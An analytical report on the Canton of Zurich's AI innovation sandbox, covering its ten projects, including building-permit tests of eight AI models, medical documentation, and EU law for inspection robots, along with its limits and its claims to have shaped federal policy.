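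To deal with the shortage of partners, the canton proposes to separate projects early into those that need a practical test and those that need only legal analysis. It also wants calls for projects on set themes, such as finance, so that related projects can support each other and one failure matters less. Both ideas would limit the damage when a partner withdraws, but they give municipalities and hospitals no more reason to take part. Requiring a provisional commitment from a partner before selection might do more, although it would make applying harder for start-ups with no contacts in the administration.

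Another limit is that a company that misses a call has to wait for the next one, and its product may be outdated by then. The canton puts the interval between calls at about 18 months, but the three calls came in 2022, 2024 and 2026, which is closer to two years. The proposed remedy is to hold calls more often and admit projects continuously.

More projects would need more staff, and the canton acknowledges that it could not go from five projects to fifty without a large investment. It therefore suggests that companies with simple questions use published guidance, those with harder ones go to a regulatory help desk, and only the most demanding cases enter the sandbox. The 49 unsuccessful applications in the third round are a good argument for a help desk, since some of those applicants presumably needed their questions answered more than they needed to test a project.

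The sandbox also has no power to keep a successful system running. The partner decides that, and the canton does not consider continued use a goal of the programme. The canton proposes to make the findings easier to reuse through thematic handbooks, a single point of access and possibly a chatbot. It also wants more exchange with the public and with non-governmental organisations, which so far have no seat on the steering committee.

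### Tests that current law forbids

Because the sandbox stays within existing law, it cannot show whether a forbidden use would be safe or useful. In the medical documentation project, for example, strict data protection requirements ruled out using the tool on patient data in a public hospital. The canton would like policymakers to clarify how tests could go beyond existing law under defined conditions, with strict supervision and safeguards.

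The new IDG will allow pilot trials without a formal legal basis, which is a small step towards this. But that exception covers only one requirement of one act, and a hospital would still have to observe professional secrecy and the law on medical devices.

Some sandboxes abroad offer companies legal protections that Zurich's cannot. In Utah, companies can apply for a relaxation of certain rules or penalties, called regulatory mitigation, while the state supervises their test, according to an overview by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The EU AI Act provides for sandboxes in which authorities impose no fines under the act on a company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith, though the company remains liable for damage to others. A Swiss robotics firm that wants to sell in the EU can learn from Zurich's sandbox how the EU AI Act probably applies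 to its product, but taking part does not protect it from European regulators.

In other respects, Zurich's difficulties are common. In *AI Sandboxes and the Private Sector* (2026), the Datasphere Initiative, which studies data governance, counted 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. In *Bridging governance and growth* (2026), published when the study was launched, it named narrow scope, limited access to data, slow reviews and an unclear path after the test as typical barriers. Zurich has tried harder to solve the data problem than a purely regulatory sandbox would, which has made it more dependent on partners.

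The canton and the Datasphere Initiative brought sandbox operators together in Zurich on 30 September 2026. The Datasphere Initiative's agenda, *International AI Sandbox Forum* (2026), lists invited speakers from Britain, Singapore, Brazil, Dubai, Utah and South Korea, among others. Working groups were to discuss how to measure a sandbox's impact, involve the public and combine technical with regulatory sandboxes. Zurich already tries to combine the two types, but it has little evidence of its sandbox's impact beyond its own accounts and a Swiss industry award in 2025. The forum's *Insights Report* followed in November 2026. Lukas Willi, who leads the Zurich sandbox, wrote it with Sophie Tomlinson of the Datasphere Initiative, so it is not an outside assessment of Zurich either.

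### The canton's claim to have shaped federal policy

The Canton of Zurich says that the sandbox contributed to the Federal Council's 2025 decision on AI regulation, and that this decision established sandboxes as an instrument for promoting innovation. It also says that the sandbox provided a basis for a "parliamentary initiative" on AI test environments from the Council of States, the chamber of the federal parliament that represents the cantons.

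That item, number 24.3140 by Matthias Michel, is in fact a postulate, which only asks the Federal Council to examine a question and report on it. A parliamentary initiative, by contrast, can lead to a bill that parliament drafts itself. The Council of States adopted Michel's postulate, which does not itself create a test environment. In a reply reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, the Federal Council wrote that, in response to the postulate, it was examining Switzerland's position and any need for action. The canton reports in *Play & Learn* that the postulate took its programme as a model, but the Federal Council's sentence does not mention Zurich.

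The evidence on the 2025 decision is weaker. The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the decision on the day the Federal Council announced it, describing it in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025) as a choice to rely on existing law and adapt it only selectively. Such a decision can recommend sandboxes, but only legislation can allow a sandbox to suspend a statutory rule. The claims that the decision endorsed sandboxes and that Zurich's example helped bring this about both rely on the canton's own account.

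Zurich's sandbox plausibly had some influence on the federal government. Zurich published its first project reports in 2023, before Michel submitted the postulate, and the Federal Chancellery hosts slides in which the canton presents the sandbox and its projects. But the federal government had other sources for the idea, including a review of regulatory sandboxes published by its State Secretariat for Economic Affairs. The sandbox's influence is clearer within the canton, where the Government Council used technical findings from the building permit project to answer a postulate from the cantonal parliament.

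## What the sandbox projects tested and found

The sandbox completed ten projects between 2022 and 2026. The building permit project tested AI models in thousands of runs, while others consisted mainly of legal analysis.

### The building permit tests

Municipalities handle most building applications in the canton, and many arrive incomplete or with mistakes. The municipality then has to ask for the missing documents, which delays even small projects. The Canton of Zurich's *AI for building permits*, published in April 2026, describes an attempt to reduce this work. The planning firm Nokema proposed the project, Byte Studio developed the software, and the engineering firm Gossweiler Ingenieure contributed knowledge of permit practice. The City of Kloten supplied several real applications with the applicants' consent.

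The team first tested general-purpose AI models on the plans for an apartment building, in 3,336 test runs. It then built a prototype for much simpler projects, such as solar panels and heat pumps. The test runs therefore do not measure how well the prototype performs.

For the tests, the team wrote questions about the plans and set a correct reference answer for each. It put the same questions to eight models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro (in a preview version), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from Google, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model received 139 queries, and the team ran each query three times to see whether a model's answers were consistent.

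A separate AI model then compared each answer with the reference and scored it from 0 (completely wrong) to 10 (a full match). This method can grade thousands of answers with little human work, but the grading model can also make mistakes, and the canton does not report checking its scores against those of human experts.

The results varied considerably by task. The table follows the German original, the Canton of Zurich's *KI bei Baubewilligungen*, because the English edition leaves out the spatial understanding result and prints the information extraction result twice.

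| Task | What worked | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial understanding | Finding north, the direction a balcony faces, or which rooms adjoin | No general weakness reported |
| Understanding context | Recognising the type of plan, or telling green space from buildings and roads, in most examples | No general weakness reported |
| Extracting information | Reading areas, roof shapes and scales, if the resolution was high enough | Measuring distances to a road or boundary consistently |
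| Counting | Counting clearly marked items, such as colour-coded fire doors | Counting windows in a complex façade |
| Measuring and calculating | Reading a distance written on the plan | Checking whether partial dimensions add up to the total |

The canton published the scores as charts, without exact error rates for each task or the name of the model behind each result. The team provides a technical report with these details on request. The team anonymised the models because it had tested them on only a few applications, which it thought were too few to support general conclusions. A more reliable assessment would need more types of building and plans of varying quality.

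No model was best on all four measures of accuracy, speed, cost and consistency. Large or crowded plans lost detail because the models can only process images up to a certain resolution. None of the models could reliably check a whole application in one step, but many checks worked once the team had divided them into smaller tasks. To count fire doors, for example, a model could first find the legend, then identify the relevant symbols and then count them.

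A query to the models cost between 0.1 and 2 centimes, and the team estimates that an extensive pre-check would cost less than 2 francs per application. These figures exclude the cost of the staff who set up and monitor the system. The canton doubts that generative AI is worth the effort for checks an official can do in a few moments.

All eight models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. These may be better at counting and measuring, but finding out would require repeating the tests. The canton expected such progress and advises offices to keep evaluating models and to build systems that let them switch models.

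### The prototype and the case for fixed rules

The prototype covers the notification procedure, in which an applicant reports a small project to the authorities and can build it without a formal permit if it meets the legal requirements. The prototype handles eight types of project: solar panels on roofs, on façades or free-standing, and in industrial zones; indoor and outdoor air-to-water heat pumps; heat pumps with geothermal probes; connections to district heating; and public charging stations.

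Finding the right procedure takes time even for these projects, because it depends on the location. A project may need a full permit or only a notification, and the municipality may handle it alone or together with the canton. If a site has several restrictions, the most demanding procedure applies. Some projects are not allowed, such as geothermal probes in certain groundwater protection zones.

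An applicant enters an address and chooses the type of project. The prototype retrieves the zones, protected areas and required distances from official maps and applies fixed if-then rules to them. The team deliberately left generative AI out of this step.

The applicant then uploads the documents. The prototype checks that they are all there, and an AI model examines their content, for instance whether the site plan has the correct scale or shows the heat pump. In one example, the model inferred that a solar panel reflects little light because the manufacturer's description mentioned anti-reflective glass. It also detected that pictures of other parts, such as the inverter, were missing. The applicant can then download a report and correct the application.

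The canton concluded that fixed rules do better than generative AI where the legal criteria are clear. This is a judgement, since the team did not run both on the same task and compare their errors, but it is well founded. The canton had already set out the criteria in a table, so a program can apply them without interpretation. The same input always gives the same result, while a generative model's answer may vary. An official can also trace every step, which makes it easier to give the reasons the law requires for a decision.

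However, a program that applies fixed rules still depends on accurate data, and if an entry is missing, it will give the same wrong answer every time. Some municipal inventories of protected buildings are missing from the central register of restrictions on land, and the register sometimes differs from the binding municipal zoning rules. Municipalities also interpret some requirements differently.

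There is less evidence for the AI checks. The canton reports that they reliably detect many formal errors but gives no figure. It leaves open whether it would be enough if 95 percent of checks were correct or whether offices would need 99 percent. If an application went through ten independent checks, all ten would be correct about 60 percent of the time at 95 percent accuracy and about 90 percent of the time at 99 percent.

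According to the legal analysis, the authority may use the prototype for support but must itself decide whether a project needs a permit. If an official follows a wrong AI recommendation and makes an unlawful decision, the public body is liable to the people affected, although it may be able to recover the cost from the software provider. A voluntary pre-check also carries some risk, because an applicant who relies in good faith on a result that looked authoritative may deserve legal protection. The authority therefore has to make clear that the result is not binding.

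### Government Council decision no. 325/2026

In 2024 the cantonal parliament asked the Government Council how AI could reduce building authorities' workload and speed up permits, and whether the law would have to change. The Council adopted its answer on 25 March 2026 as decision no. 325/2026. The decision, recorded in the Canton of Zurich's *Auszug aus dem Protokoll des Regierungsrates des Kantons Zürich* (2026), is a single paragraph that sends a report to parliament. That report, the Canton of Zurich's *Beschluss des Kantonsrates zum Postulat KR-Nr. 40/2024 betreffend KI im Baubewilligungsverfahren* (2026), contains the reasoning.

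The Council concluded that AI could make the procedure more efficient and improve its quality if offices use it selectively, but that it would not solve every problem. It agreed with the sandbox team that fixed rules are preferable where the criteria are clear. They also agreed that full automation is not realistic at present and that people must remain responsible for decisions. The Council also expected noticeable gains from smaller improvements and from digitising existing procedures consistently, with uniform data.

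The Council also relied on *Studie zur Evaluation des KI-/Automatisierungspotenzials im Baubewilligungsverfahren*, a second study, by Jost, Schneider and Walzer (2026). The canton's Building Directorate commissioned the three researchers, from the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland (FHNW), to examine the whole permit process. They identified 15 areas for action and saw the greatest short-term potential before an application is submitted, for example in better information and automatic pre-checks. They also found that fixed rules would be enough for many of the improvements. The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because all three researchers also advised the sandbox project, as did the officials who reviewed their study.

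Parliament did not get a concrete answer about changing the law because, according to the Council, neither study could establish what needed amending. The Council said offices would therefore have to clarify questions such as data protection, official secrecy and liability before each measure. Training AI on building plans also raises a copyright problem, since most plans are protected.

The Council also did not commit to introducing the prototype. The responsible offices are first to examine and rank the proposals from both studies, and trials with selected municipalities may follow. The Council was wary of overloading the canton and the municipalities, which are still introducing eBaugesucheZH, the online platform that becomes compulsory for all building applications on 1 April 2027. It asked parliament to treat the matter as settled.

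### Confidential texts and patient data

The team could send the building plans to outside models because the applicants had agreed to their use and the team was only testing. An office that wants to use AI on confidential texts every day has to check more closely which data a tool receives and where it runs.

According to the Canton of Zurich's *Phase I* page, the machine translation project examined whether offices may and should use generic, publicly accessible translation tools for texts that often contain sensitive information and specialist terms. The commercial register of the Canton of Schwyz and the Canton of Zurich's integration unit each contributed a case study. The Canton of Zurich's 2023 leaflet sets a workable limit by allowing only public data in commercial AI tools. Staff could paste a published notice into a public translator, but not a letter about a family's situation.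 For the letter, the office would need a tool it runs itself or one from a provider whose contract meets the IDG's requirements.

Even when confidentiality is not a problem, machine translation may not be good enough. The Canton of Zurich's *Machine Translation* concludes that human translators remain indispensable for official documents. Commercial register extracts suit machine translation well because they are public and repetitive, and several cantons adopted the tool for them after the test in Schwyz.

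Medical reports are much harder. The documentation project looked at software from the company MPAssist that transcribes doctors' dictation and structures their reports. The resulting guide, the Canton of Zurich's *AI in medical documentation*, describes several requirements that help explain why the team could not use patient data in a public hospital:

- Besides having a legal basis under the IDG, the hospital must submit any AI project for a pre-check, because the guide treats AI as a new technology that poses particular risks.
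- Professional secrecy bars an outside provider from reading the data unless the provider's employees sign confidentiality agreements and become part of the hospital's chain of responsibility. Large cloud companies can rarely arrange this.
- The hospital should avoid American providers that are subject to the CLOUD Act.

Removing names is no more reliable for medical reports than for social assistance files, and a report stripped of every identifying detail, such as a rare disease or a treatment date, is of little use. Stephanie Volz, who heads the ITSL and co-wrote the guide, considers it unfeasible in practice to anonymise medical reports lawfully. Hospitals can encrypt the data and keep the key, but according to the guide this is not always feasible and can be expensive. The guide doesn't describe a general ban, so a public hospital that met all the conditions could still use such software.

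Private practices have somewhat more freedom because the federal Data Protection Act, which applies to them, lets them transfer data to certified American companies without extra data protection measures. But professional secrecy still applies, so they too must keep the provider from reading the reports.

Whether the software is also a medical device depends on what it does with the content. A tool that only transcribes dictation or improves the wording is probably an administrative aid. If a tool interprets clinical information, suggests possible diagnoses or supports treatment recommendations, the provider has to examine whether it is a medical device. If it is, the provider must also determine its risk class. Summaries are a borderline case because a tool that selects which findings to mention can influence a doctor's judgement.

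The city hospital, Stadtspital Zürich, avoided many of the cloud problems by running its models locally. Its eye clinic wanted AI to help detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) in images of patients' eyes. According to the Canton of Zurich, no commercial provider met the strict requirements of a public hospital, so the project team built a modular platform from open-source software. The team also developed a method that other departments could use to evaluate diagnostic systems.

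The clinic was still subject to other laws even though it built the platform in-house. A diagnostic system raises questions of medical device law as well as data protection, and experienced ophthalmologists had to assess the results. The Canton of Zurich's press release described the local models as a reliable aid to diagnosis, but neither it nor the final report gives the number of cases of the disease the models found or missed. The project is therefore better evidence that a public hospital can build such a platform than that the diagnoses are accurate.

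### Inspection robots and EU law

ANYbotics, a Zurich company, makes robots that inspect energy plants and other critical infrastructure on their own. To sell them in the EU, it has to comply with EU law. The Canton of Zurich's *Phase II* page lists four EU laws that the project examined: the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Data Act.

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits some applications, sets requirements for high-risk systems and imposes transparency duties. The Machinery Regulation covers machine safety, so it is relevant to AI that controls a robot or performs a safety function. Software that stops a robot from hitting a worker, for example, could raise questions under both laws. A manufacturer therefore has to classify the robot under each law and work out how the requirements fit together before it can plan the design and paperwork.

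The team proposed meeting the requirements through certification and technical standards. It tried out AI compliance software from the company Modulos and used the robot as an example to prepare for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. This standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate would not by itself show that a particular robot is safe. The team also consulted authorities in Germany and Liechtenstein.

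The analysis appeared in November 2025. The Canton of Zurich noted that the EU requirements and the links between the AI Act and the machinery rules kept changing during the project. A Swiss manufacturer can use the analysis to identify the questions it has to answer, but would need to check the current text and deadlines of each law before planning a launch.

### The other five projects

Three of the other projects dealt mainly with law. The smart parking project examined how a town can use cameras in public to count free spaces without intruding on people's privacy, and found that it can do so by building data protection into the system from the start. The City of Frauenfeld has used the system since the test and has expanded it. The project on autonomous vehicles and machines explained technical standards, road approval and data protection to manufacturers. It found that a company that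 retrofits an existing farm vehicle to drive itself may need to have the whole product certified again.

In the school project, pupils scanned handwritten maths and spelling exercises with a smartphone, and software corrected them. The Innovation Sandbox for AI's *Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2023) explains the data protection and copyright rules for a state school in Zurich and warns that other cantons apply similar rules differently.

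Two projects were more technical. The runway project examined whether AI could find cracks in high-resolution drone images, and the canton sees this as a complement to manual inspection. The other used sensors on the Reidholz railway bridge in Wädenswil to measure the actual loads from passing trains, and the team used the data to develop scenarios for the bridge's remaining service life. The team also clarified questions of liability and data protection, and concluded that sensors should supplement on-site inspections.

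### What held the projects back

The Canton of Zurich concludes from all ten projects that the AI itself was rarely the main problem. Image recognition for parking and speech recognition for medical reports already worked well. It was harder to get data, connect a system to existing software and procedures, settle who was responsible for it and persuade staff to use it.

This is the judgement of the people who ran the projects, who did not measure how much each obstacle contributed. The selection process also favours such a result, because the steering committee rates applications on readiness for testing, which tends to keep out immature technology. The building permit project is a partial exception, because its models could not reliably count windows or check dimensions, and better access to data would not have fixed that for ordinary PDF plans. But if a building's data are already in a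 digital model, an office can check them with fixed rules and does not need AI to read the drawing.

The canton regards access to data as the most effective way to help AI providers. After the runway project, IBM Research published its annotated drone images, so other developers can now use them to train and compare their systems. Public bodies could also publish other non-confidential data. Patient records might be useful too, but they will remain difficult to publish.

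The canton found that existing law already answered many of the legal questions, but that most products fall under several areas of law at once. A company that checks only data protection may discover too late that its product counts as a medical device. The canton therefore wants companies to clarify legal questions early and supervisory authorities to respond quickly. In the documentation project, the canton brought more than ten start-ups together with the responsible data protection authority, which such companies rarely get to meet directly.

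Technology firms often cannot judge whether their system's answers are right, so the canton considers it essential that specialists test the answers systematically. It also observed that many pilots never become regular services because nobody integrates them into the systems staff already use. This could still happen to the building permit prototype, which is not connected to eBaugesucheZH. The Government Council has not decided whether to build a connection.
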